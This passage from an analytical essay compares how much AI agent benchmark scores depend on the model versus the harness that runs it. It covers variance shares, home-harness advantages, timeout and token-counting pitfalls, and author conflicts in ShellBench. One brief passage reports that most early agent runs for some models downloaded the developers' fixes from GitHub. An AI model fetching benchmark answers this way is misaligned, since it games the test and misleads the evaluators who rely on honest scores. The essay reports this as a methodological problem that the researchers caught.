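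Wang and colleagues' medical study is the most careful of these. They ran every pair of model and harness three times on each of 107 tasks, 8,025 attempts in all, so they could measure chance separately. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. The shares vary a lot by task type. On questions about long patient histories, where an agent has to search files too large for its context window, the harness and the interaction together account for 40%. On planning tasks, where agents rarely succeed, reruns account for about as much of the variance as the model.

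Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, also finds more variation between models than between harnesses. According to Liu and Han, five harnesses span 4.9 points with one model, and twelve models span 16.8 points in one harness. The models would tend to span a wider range simply because there are more of them, but after a rough correction for this, they are still about 2.4 times as spread out as the harnesses. However, most of the scores are from single runs, and 4.9 points is well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified.

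In Vats and Golev's experiment, the harness effect was largest for MiniMax M2.5, at 8 points, and was 2 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Within a harness, the two models differed by 4 to 10 points. A second table in the paper lists slightly fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply, and using those counts would make the ratio 0.55 instead of 0.69.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the strongest support for large harness effects outside coding. Starace registered his hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then gave five models 139 GAIA questions in three harnesses, with three attempts at each. One harness was a plain loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. The size of the harness effect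 differed significantly between models, which is direct evidence that model and harness interact. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the harness, but the data contradicted this prediction.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts that hit a software fault, which mostly affected Claude models in the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other harnesses, contrary to the registered plan, so some of the gap may reflect the tool. The difference between the best and worst of three harnesses can never be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when the harnesses are equally good. This matters little for a 28-point gap, but it does matter for the 4-point gap between GPT-5.5's harnesses on the easier questions.

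Gaps of several points are common elsewhere too. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, ran ten models in five harnesses under two conditions. A given model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 3.5 to 15.4 points, with a median of 8.6.

### Why a ratio doesn't travel

A harness effect for one model depends only on that model, the harnesses compared and the tasks. A variance ratio also depends on every other model and harness in the grid, and so does the interaction between a single model and harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher in Goose than the averages predicted. When the analysis left out another model, Qwen3.8, that figure fell to 1.9 because the averages changed, even though GLM-5.3-Flash's own scores stayed the same.

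The answer also depends on what one measures. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the model affected pass rates somewhat more than the harness did, but changing the harness altered the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, compared with about a third at most for changing the model. (Each harness reports its own count, and they may not all count the same way, so 40 could be too high.) Liu and Han found that the harness's effect on cost also varies with the model. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another.

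*Just a Wrapper?*, a post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses HAL's data to predict each agent's accuracy from its price and the benchmark. Adding the identity of the harness improves the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching from HAL's general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

This supports the Binding Constraint Thesis less than it appears to. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. The analysis is useful to a buyer deciding what to choose for a given budget. Most of HAL's specialised harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, and the GAIA scores have the unexplained jumps described earlier. Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and add that the results depend on using HAL's general harness as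 the baseline.

They measure changes in ranking with Kendall's τ, which is better than a raw count of reversals. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. On GAIA, τ between the two harnesses is 0.17, which means about 58% of pairs keep their order, compared with 50% for random rankings. But τ still treats a half-point lead the same as a 30-point lead, so it needs a margin of error as much as the count does.

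### What else has to stay fixed

Even in a complete grid, a difference attributed to the harness can come from something else, such as computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model, harness and tasks the same and ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing-resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark specifies, and shut the task down if it used more. The loosest had no limit. The pass rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest, which is more than any gap between models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

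As resources rose to about three times the specified amount, crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points while the pass rate rose by almost 4, because agents could now solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

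Resources can therefore favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages and, under a strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and pass. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

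Internet access can matter far more. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network. The code that connects a harness to a benchmark also needs checking. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

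Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by keeping the software environment, time limits and model settings the same across their grid. But the same limit can affect harnesses differently. The minimal harness failed some tasks because the agent ran out of steps, so a limit of 100 steps might have narrowed the gap between the harnesses. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would show how much the result depends on the limit.

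### The smallest useful experiment

Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Four of their own scores show what such an experiment can estimate:

| | Improved | Full | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 1.5 |

GLM-5.1 leads by an average of 1.25 points across the two harnesses, and the full harness adds an average of 5.25 points across the two models. The interaction is the difference between the two models' gains from the full harness, which is 7.5 points. With one run per cell, nobody could tell that interaction from luck, so each cell needs at least two runs, and the testers should publish each run's score separately.

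The number of tasks is the harder requirement. The difference between two gains combines the errors of four scores, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of the gap between two scores, or 7 to 10 points here. The 7.5-point interaction falls inside that range. It is also the largest of the nine possible interactions in the full table, which makes it more likely to be due to luck. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference between two harnesses 80% of the time. Detecting a 5-point interaction equally often would take about twice as many tasks, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains. Extra runs can replace some of those tasks, but they reduce only the random variation between runs, not the variation due to which tasks the benchmark includes.

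In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banking rules. One model ranked first when a reviewer checked its actions and last when it had to search for the rules, and its two scores differed by 11.5 points. Even with 3,120 attempts, the test for interaction between model and harness gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning about relying on a single harness.

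From a two-by-two experiment of adequate size, a developer can learn whether one model leads in each harness, how much each model gains from switching harnesses, and whether those gains differ. To claim a reversal, the testers need one model to lead clearly in the first harness and the other to lead clearly in the second. Estimating how much harnesses matter in general takes a larger and more representative selection than two. *When Agents Fail* (2026) comes closer, testing four models in four general-purpose harnesses on each of four benchmarks, with four attempts at every task.

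## Whether models do better in their maker's own harness

Most interactions between a model and a harness are hard to predict, but many developers assume that Claude will solve more tasks in Claude Code, and GPT more in Codex, than in someone else's harness.

Such an advantage could come from how a company trains its model. If the training includes records of agents working in the company's own harness, the model learns that harness's tool names and exact request formats, and some of these habits won't suit another harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. The advantage could also come from the harness, if the company designs it to suit the model. OpenAI does this with its Codex instructions and the memory settings it used on ARC-AGI-3.

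The experiment shows that the training effect can be large, but not how large it is in commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models to developers who use other harnesses, so they have good reason to train for unfamiliar tools. Liu and Han mention that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) advertises a 2.4-point gain for its GLM model in its own harness over Claude Code, a figure that Zhipu, as the seller, has no reason to understate.

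### The pattern that would confirm it

Suppose model A has the native harness h₁ and model B has the native harness h₂. Running both models in both harnesses gives a measure of home advantage:

H = [y(A,h₁) − y(A,h₂)] + [y(B,h₂) − y(B,h₁)]

Each model and each harness appears in H once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so α and β cancel and only the interaction terms and chance remain. In the invented table from the first section, A scores 11 points higher in its maker's harness than in the other one, and B scores 6 points higher in its maker's harness, so H is 17.

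A positive H for one pair of models isn't enough to show that models generally do better in their maker's own harness. It may be an accident of those two models, or A may benefit from its own harness while B doesn't. The hypothesis predicts that H is positive for most pairs of makers and that both halves contribute. If A's harness is better overall, though, B may score higher in it even though B's own harness suits B. Testing other companies' models in both harnesses helps detect this, because their scores show how good each harness is for models that neither maker had in mind.

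Few testers run Claude in Codex or GPT in Claude Code. More often, they run each model in its native harness and in a third-party one. That is enough for a developer choosing between those two harnesses, but it doesn't isolate how well the model fits its native harness, because the difference in scores also reflects β, the general quality of each harness. A native harness can win because it is well engineered, and a tie can hide a real advantage from fit if the third-party harness is better in general.

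### Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks

Arjmandi used this second design in *Harness or Model?* (2026). He ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, then ran both in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. Arjmandi's company, evolutionID, has a platform that runs all three harnesses, so it has no obvious reason to favor one.

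The tasks came from four of the company's private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models probably hadn't seen the answers. Arjmandi selected 80 of 256 tasks, and each model attempted them twice in each harness.

| Model | Native | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
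| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These results do not establish that the harnesses are equally good, as Arjmandi states. The data for Opus are compatible with a native harness that is anywhere from 10 points worse to 7 points better. To support a claim of equality, a tester chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 5 points, and checks that the whole interval lies within it. Neither interval lies within 5 points of zero. Arjmandi had expected the design to detect differences of about 12 points.

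The 80 tasks also overrepresent those on which Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed. Arjmandi first ran all 256 tasks once in the two native harnesses and kept every task on which the two models disagreed. Those tasks make up 30% of the 80 but only 9% of the full set, so the averages don't describe the company's work in general.

The close result also depends on how timeouts are scored. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. With Opus, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs and the native harness in one. Eleven of those 32 runs still passed. An earlier design document said timeouts would count as failures. Under that rule, deepagents would lose those 11 passes, and the native harness would lead by about 6 points with Opus and about 3 with GPT-5.5. Both leads could still be due to chance.

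### Opposite signs on two kinds of task

The overall difference of −1.25 points for Opus averages two opposite results, weighted by the number of tasks. On the 61 tasks from company codebases, Opus scored 9.0 points lower in its native harness than in deepagents, with an interval from −17.2 to −0.8. On the 19 contest tasks, it scored 23.7 points higher in its native harness, with an interval from +2.6 to +44.7. GPT-5.5 shows no such split because it solved every contest task in both harnesses.

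Arjmandi tested the split by shuffling the two labels at random among the tasks. A contrast this large appeared in only 0.3% of shuffles, but that figure assumes he chose the split before seeing the results. His plan did predict that a native advantage might depend on the type of task, but he picked these two groups after looking at the scores. He could have compared the three codebases in his selection, or hard tasks with easy ones, and with enough ways of dividing 80 tasks, one of them will tend to show a large contrast by chance. Nobody can correct for this exactly, because there is no record of how many splits he considered.

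The 23.7-point difference also comes from only nine more successful runs out of 38. A replication should name the two groups in advance and include many more contest tasks. Until that is done, the split justifies further testing but is a poor basis for choosing a harness.

### Why Arjmandi withdrew his cost figures

The August version of the paper gave cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8, which Arjmandi withdrew in September after finding an error in the software that counted tokens. When a harness resends a conversation, the model's provider can reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it. Some software includes these cached tokens in its count of input tokens, and some leaves them out. Arjmandi's program added them whenever it recognised the label, so it counted them twice for deepagents, whose count already included them. For a run with 1,000 input tokens, including 900 from the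 cache and 50 newly stored there, the program recorded 1,950.

The error affected only the third-party harness, so it looked like a harness effect, and the original paper even offered an explanation for the extra tokens. Other comparisons could contain the same mistake unnoticed, because it doesn't show up in pass rates. It could also have affected the 40-fold difference in tokens that Vats and Golev reported.

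After correction, deepagents costs an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi checked these estimates against his actual spending. The OpenAI figures agreed to within 4%, but more than a quarter of the Anthropic spending had no matching record, because 58 runs ended without a token count. The ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 depending on which harness those runs used, so it is unclear which harness is cheaper for that model.

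### Claude Code against two third-party harnesses

Liu and Han's experiment is larger and gives tighter limits. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, repeated many of the runs, and asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one.

No harness was best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the seventh model. Four models attempted the other 445 tasks, and Liu and Han compared each pair of harnesses on each model. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval for the difference stayed within 5 points. The near-tie in average scores reported earlier between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent holds to within 2 points, though the difference could be larger for a single model.

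In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. If Liu and Han had done only the second run, they could have published a harness effect that their first run contradicts.

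Only one of the seven models was at home in Claude Code, which makes the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 the most relevant to the hypothesis:

| Tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved out of the 45 hardest | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| 391 other tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

Claude Code has no lead on the hard tasks. It leads by about 2 points on the others, and the intervals for the true lead run from roughly 0 to 4 points. Scores on those other tasks are close to 100%, so the lead couldn't be much larger.

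Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 2.0 points with Opus but trailed it by an average of 0.5 points with the three models from other companies, as would be expected if models do better in their maker's own harness. Relative to OpenCode, however, Claude Code did better with the other companies' models than with Opus, mostly because OpenCode did badly with one Qwen model. OpenCode stopped when that model's replies exceeded the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

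Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its shell, and then replaced the whole program with a version from a year earlier. In each case, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the 45 hard tasks. A model that depended heavily on the exact tools of its native harness should have lost more than that. They also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three harnesses.

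METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result for longer tasks. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in one of two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results, and Triframe adds an adviser that the agent consults before every action. METR found that Claude Code did not appear to beat these harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5.

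METR had a mild stake in this result, since it supports the scores METR had already published. The measurement is also imprecise. A reply on METR's behalf, in the discussion of the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, concedes that the margins of error are large but says they come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks, which affects every model alike. The same reasoning makes a comparison of two harnesses on the same tasks more reliable, but the comparison could still have missed a moderate advantage for models in their maker's harness.

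Opus 4.5 is also the model that gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. METR's finding suggests that CORE-Agent was a poor harness for this model, and that another good third-party harness might have produced much of the same gain. This explanation is likely but not certain, because METR's tasks differ from CORE-Bench's.

### Claude in Codex and GPT in Claude Code

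The experiments so far compare native harnesses with third-party ones. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also runs Anthropic's models in OpenAI's harness and OpenAI's models in Anthropic's. The benchmark has 67 office tasks that involve several languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement an agent meets. The last row is the average of the five models that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made.

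| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Five other models | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.768 | 0.760 |

For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, H is 0.225 − 0.007, or about 0.22, which is very large, but it comes entirely from Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scores almost the same in both companies' harnesses, and so do the five other models on average, so GPT-5.5 gets no visible benefit from its maker's harness.

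Opus 4.8 does better in Claude Code than in any other harness, as the hypothesis predicts. Opus 4.7 does equally well in Hermes, a third-party harness, and its low scores are mainly in Codex. A strong score in the maker's own harness and a weak one in a rival's both raise H, but only the strong score gives a developer a reason to prefer the maker's harness over a good third-party one. The low Codex scores could also come from the software that connected Claude to Codex. Liu and Han needed a translation layer to run other companies' models in Claude Code, and a fault in such a layer would look the same in the scores as a poor fit between model and harness.

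The published scores should also be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues label them "Pass@1", which normally means one attempt per task, but each is the best of three complete runs. Taking the best run raises the scores of inconsistent combinations of model and harness more than those of steady ones. They also report a second score that takes the best attempt at each task separately. On that measure, GPT-5.5 scores 0.905 in Codex and 0.815 in Claude Code, so a home advantage does appear. However, the Claude Code score is identical to that of its best single run, which would mean that neither of the other two runs did better on any of the 67 tasks. That is hard to believe when the same model gained about 0.1 from its extra attempts in Codex.

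*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) found that models from three makers did not consistently do better in their maker's own harness. Each model worked in that harness and in OpenCode, with two runs in each. In the benchmark's unusual task, each model had to improve the harness of another, simpler agent. The score measures how much of the gap between that agent's starting score and a perfect one the model closed, so 0.5 means half the gap.

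The table shows the native score minus the OpenCode score. Ursekar and colleagues treat any difference smaller than the value in the last row as too small to measure.

| Model and native harness | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
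| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Smallest measurable difference | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.035 |

OpenCode is ahead in 11 of the 20 pairs and the native harness in nine. Among the 11 differences large enough to measure, the native harness leads in six. The harness does make a difference, since some of the gaps are large, but the gaps go in both directions. Opus 5 did better in OpenCode on all four tasks, while Kimi K3 did better in its native harness on all four. Kimi K3's largest lead in its native harness, on OfficeQA, is uncertain because its two OpenCode runs scored 0.23 and 0.59, and the higher score matches its native-harness scores.

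The clearest support for the hypothesis is on GAIA, where both GPT models did much better in Codex. Ursekar and colleagues tried two more third-party harnesses on this task, and Codex still beat the best of them by 0.179 for Sol and 0.131 for Terra. GAIA was also the only one of the four tasks where the agent the models had to improve did not work at all at the start. Codex may help GPT more with building a program from scratch than with improving an existing one, but one task isn't enough to show that.

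The two studies that found large home advantages found them for different companies. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude depends on its maker's harness, while GPT hardly does. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, GPT gains a lot from its maker's harness on one task, while Opus does better in another harness. The most reasonable conclusion is that certain models suit certain harnesses for certain kinds of work, and that the maker's name is a weak guide to which ones.

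### Terminal-Bench's partly filled grid

Terminal-Bench's reference harness is Terminus-2, which the benchmark's team wrote. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic. At every step, the model has to write an analysis, a plan and its commands in one structured block of text. Codex instead uses the tool requests built into OpenAI's interface, so GPT models running in Terminus-2 don't use the format their maker chose.

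Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, list the pairings they tested for version 2.1 of the benchmark:

| Harness | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models | Google's models | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | | | GLM 5.1 |
| Codex | | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.4 mini, 5.5 | | |
| Gemini CLI | | | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro | |
| Terminus-2 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.4 mini, 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 | GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 |

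The design is partly crossed, covering 20 of the 44 possible pairings of model and harness. All eleven models ran in Terminus-2, so any two of them can be compared in a harness that neither maker wrote. Eight models also ran in their maker's own harness, so each of those can be compared across its native harness and a third-party one.

The grid cannot show whether Codex suits GPT better than Claude, because no Claude model ran in Codex. GLM 5.1 is the only model that ran in another model developer's harness, Claude Code. If switching from Terminus-2 to Claude Code raised the Claude models' scores more than GLM's, that would be evidence that Claude Code suits Claude models in particular, and not just that it is a good harness. Such a difference may be hard to detect, because Z.ai offers GLM through an interface modelled on Anthropic's and may have prepared it for Claude Code.

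At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scores about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scores about 30 points higher. These are among the largest advantages reported for a model in its maker's own harness. When Buchanan and colleagues gave the agents up to 32 times as long, most of the gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap for the mini model shrank to 5 points. The models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus-2, but they needed more time than the normal limits allowed.

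Arjmandi's times are consistent with this. With GPT-5.5, completed runs took a median of 280 seconds in Codex and 420 in deepagents. With Opus 4.8, the medians were 392 seconds in its native harness and 596 in deepagents, which also made about twice as many tool calls. A native harness may therefore help mainly by getting a model to the answer sooner, in which case the measured advantage depends on how strict the time limit is. The data don't show whether Codex is equally fast with other companies' models, because those cells are empty.

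A benchmark's own software can also lower a native harness's score. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Z.ai repaired environments where Claude Code crashed because they lacked a small program it needs. Z.ai reports that the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Anyone comparing Claude Code with Terminus-2 before the repairs would have treated those crashes as evidence against Claude Code's fit with Claude.

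*From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that, on the public leaderboard for version 2.0, the same model's scores differ between harnesses by much more than the reported margins of error. Those margins account for chance, but not for unequal time limits or a missing program.

Companies already mix these harnesses in their launch tables. According to Buchanan and colleagues, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported Terminus-2 results but used Codex for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4's scores differ by 20 points between the two harnesses, so this choice favored OpenAI's models, and the table did not compare the models under equal conditions.

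### When a ranking of products is the right comparison

Testing each model in its native harness is still reasonable when the result is a ranking of products, such as Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. The company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes tests of complete coding agents on software tasks, with reliability, token use, cost and running time reported beside the score. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains that the time covers the agent's whole run, not only the model's replies. That is the right choice for buyers, who wait for the whole run, and it captures any speed that a native harness adds.

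Such a ranking is less useful to a team that plans to run the winning model in its own harness, because the model may be slower or less accurate there.

The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. The index is a simple average of three benchmarks, covering code changes, command-line work and questions about existing code. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, the Chinese edition of the methodology, lists 132 tasks for the first and 66 for the second, so one command-line task counts as much as two code changes. Few teams divide their work in those proportions. If the split in Arjmandi's results for Opus is real, the native harness is the better choice when contest-style problems make up more than about 28% of the work, and deepagents is better below that. These problems made up 24% of his selection. A team should therefore check the separate scores for the kind of work it does before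 the average.

A product ranking is more useful when the publisher also compares harnesses running the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* preserves an older version of the index, which included a chart of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. A buyer who sees Claude Code near the top of the main table can use such a chart to check whether a third-party harness would do as well. If it would, the buyer can choose it and avoid tying the team to one company's models.

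Harnesses change quickly, but measured scores may stay accurate longer than measured costs. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Scores did not improve significantly across the releases, while the number of tokens used nearly doubled.

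## ShellBench and other comparisons run by a harness's own developers

Many comparisons of harnesses come from people who develop one of them. In November 2026, a team that included maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants, published the benchmark ShellBench. OpenClaw ranked first of the five harnesses, by 0.01 percentage points. The team did not present this as a victory, and concluded mainly that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of harness. But the details it published show how a harness author's ordinary decisions can change the ranking.

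### What ShellBench tested

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models in OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant for four people or answering a clinic's email. The tasks are based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Independent developers then built folders of realistic files around the scenarios. The median task has 188 files, and some files are out of date or contradict one another.

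In each harness, each model attempted each of the 100 tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, so every pair of model and harness has 900 runs. Twelve models and five harnesses make 60 pairs, but Koc and colleagues left out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes because they would have had to modify Hermes to keep its requests with one provider. The remaining 59 pairs produced 53,100 runs.

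Ten tasks have code tests. The other 90 have lists of criteria, usually seven or eight, and a run passes only if it meets every one. GPT-6.1 Sol judged these runs, although it was also one of the twelve contestants.

The table gives pass rates in percent for the four best models, and the average for the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon | Eleven models |
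|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 45.23 |
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 54.6 | 45.22 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 45.11 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 45.04 |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 42.87 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 44.69 |

The other eight models average between 18.8% and 47.4%. OpenClaw's lead over Pi amounts to about one run out of 9,900.

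Koc and colleagues report no margin of error for these averages, but they do report that each pair's pass rate typically had a standard deviation of 2 points over its three attempts. That implies a 95% margin of error of about 1 point for the difference between two harness averages, and about 1.4 points for the difference between two model averages. The first four harnesses are therefore tied, and so are the first three models. Claude Code trails by more than 2 points, which is more than chance variation between runs would usually produce. A different set of 100 tasks could change all of these differences by more than rerunning the same tasks would.

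The model accounts for 95.7% of the variance in the eleven-model grid, the harness for 0.4%, and their interaction, together with chance, for 4.0%. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the harness's rises to 16.5%. The ratio of harness variance to model variance is about 0.04 for all eleven models and 0.4 for the best five, compared with 7.8 in the three-by-three experiment. In this large grid too, the model matters more than the harness, even among the five best models.

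The choice of harness still changes which model scores higher in some close comparisons. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. All three OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Claude Code, but Astra and Sol did no better in Codex than in Hermes. As in the earlier tests of native harnesses, using a rival company's harness lowered scores more than using the maker's own harness raised them.

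Koc and colleagues compare harnesses only over the eleven models that ran in all five, and they treat effort levels as comparable only within a model. They also point out that changing the harness changes the prompt, tools and runtime together, so the scores can't show which of these caused a difference.

### Who ran and paid for ShellBench

Koc and one other author work for the OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit, and six of the 22 authors maintain OpenClaw. Half of the authors work for Parsewave, a company that also creates training tasks for AI labs. Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing. Meta gave the team non-public access to Muse Wonder Full, one of the models tested. Staff at Google's Kaggle ran the tasks intended for public release, and Google's Gemini was also one of the models tested.

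All of this appears in the paper's author list, an appendix or the acknowledgements, but no separate statement explains what the authors stand to gain. The acknowledgements thank a "ShellBench Council" for feedback throughout the study but do not name its members or describe its powers, so readers have no reason to treat it as independent oversight.

### Where an author's interest can act

The people who run a comparison make many judgement calls. They may unknowingly favour a harness because they want it to do well, or simply because they know it well.

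A decision can change how models rank within a harness only if it affects some models' scores more than others. A decision that raises every model's score equally in one harness can still change how that harness ranks against others.

| Decision | Can it distort the ranking of harnesses? | Can it distort the ranking of models inside one harness? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and criteria | Yes, if they suit the author's harness | Yes, if they suit some models |
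| Development on the test tasks | Yes | Yes, if the author worked mainly with one model |
| Connecting rival harnesses to the test | Yes | Only if a fault affects some models more |
| Default settings and budgets | Yes | Yes, because models differ in speed and habits |
| Choice of grader | Only if output differs between harnesses | Yes, if the grader favours some models |
| Treatment of crashes | Yes | Yes, if crashes are concentrated in certain models |
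| Choice of results to publish | Yes | Only if the author omits models or runs selectively |

A harness's developers usually have a stake in how it ranks against other harnesses. OpenClaw, for example, works with models from many companies, so its maintainers have no obvious reason to prefer Astra to Fable. But favoring their own harness can still unintentionally distort the ranking of models.

### Tasks, criteria and missing files

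OpenClaw is meant for personal assistance, while Claude Code and Codex began as tools for programmers. A benchmark of errands and appointments therefore tests OpenClaw on the work it was designed for. Such tasks are reasonable to test because many people want help with them, but the ranking may not hold for other kinds of work. Koc and colleagues do not name the assistants whose users supplied the requests. If many of those users used OpenClaw, the tasks will resemble what its developers already see every day.

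The pass criteria matter as much as the tasks. In one task, the user asks for a restaurant recommendation and the exact files used to decide on budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, they failed only because they did not name the required files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex but only one of nine in OpenClaw.

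The user asked for the files, so the criterion is fair. But 77 of the tasks have similar criteria, and under all-or-nothing grading an answer that leaves out a filename fails just as one that includes a closed restaurant does. Koc and colleagues also rescored the runs without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. Codex then moved from fourth place to first, and OpenClaw from first to fourth.

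In 711 runs, the agent left no files and so failed every criterion. Koc and colleagues chose to count these runs as failures. Such runs made up between 10% and 19% of the total in each of four model-harness pairs: Muse Wonder Full and Gemini 4 Carbon in Claude Code, and Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Pi. OpenClaw had hardly any. The last column below shows the averages without these runs, calculated from the published shares.

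| Harness | As published | Without source and outdated-information criteria | Without runs that left no files |
|---|---|---|---|
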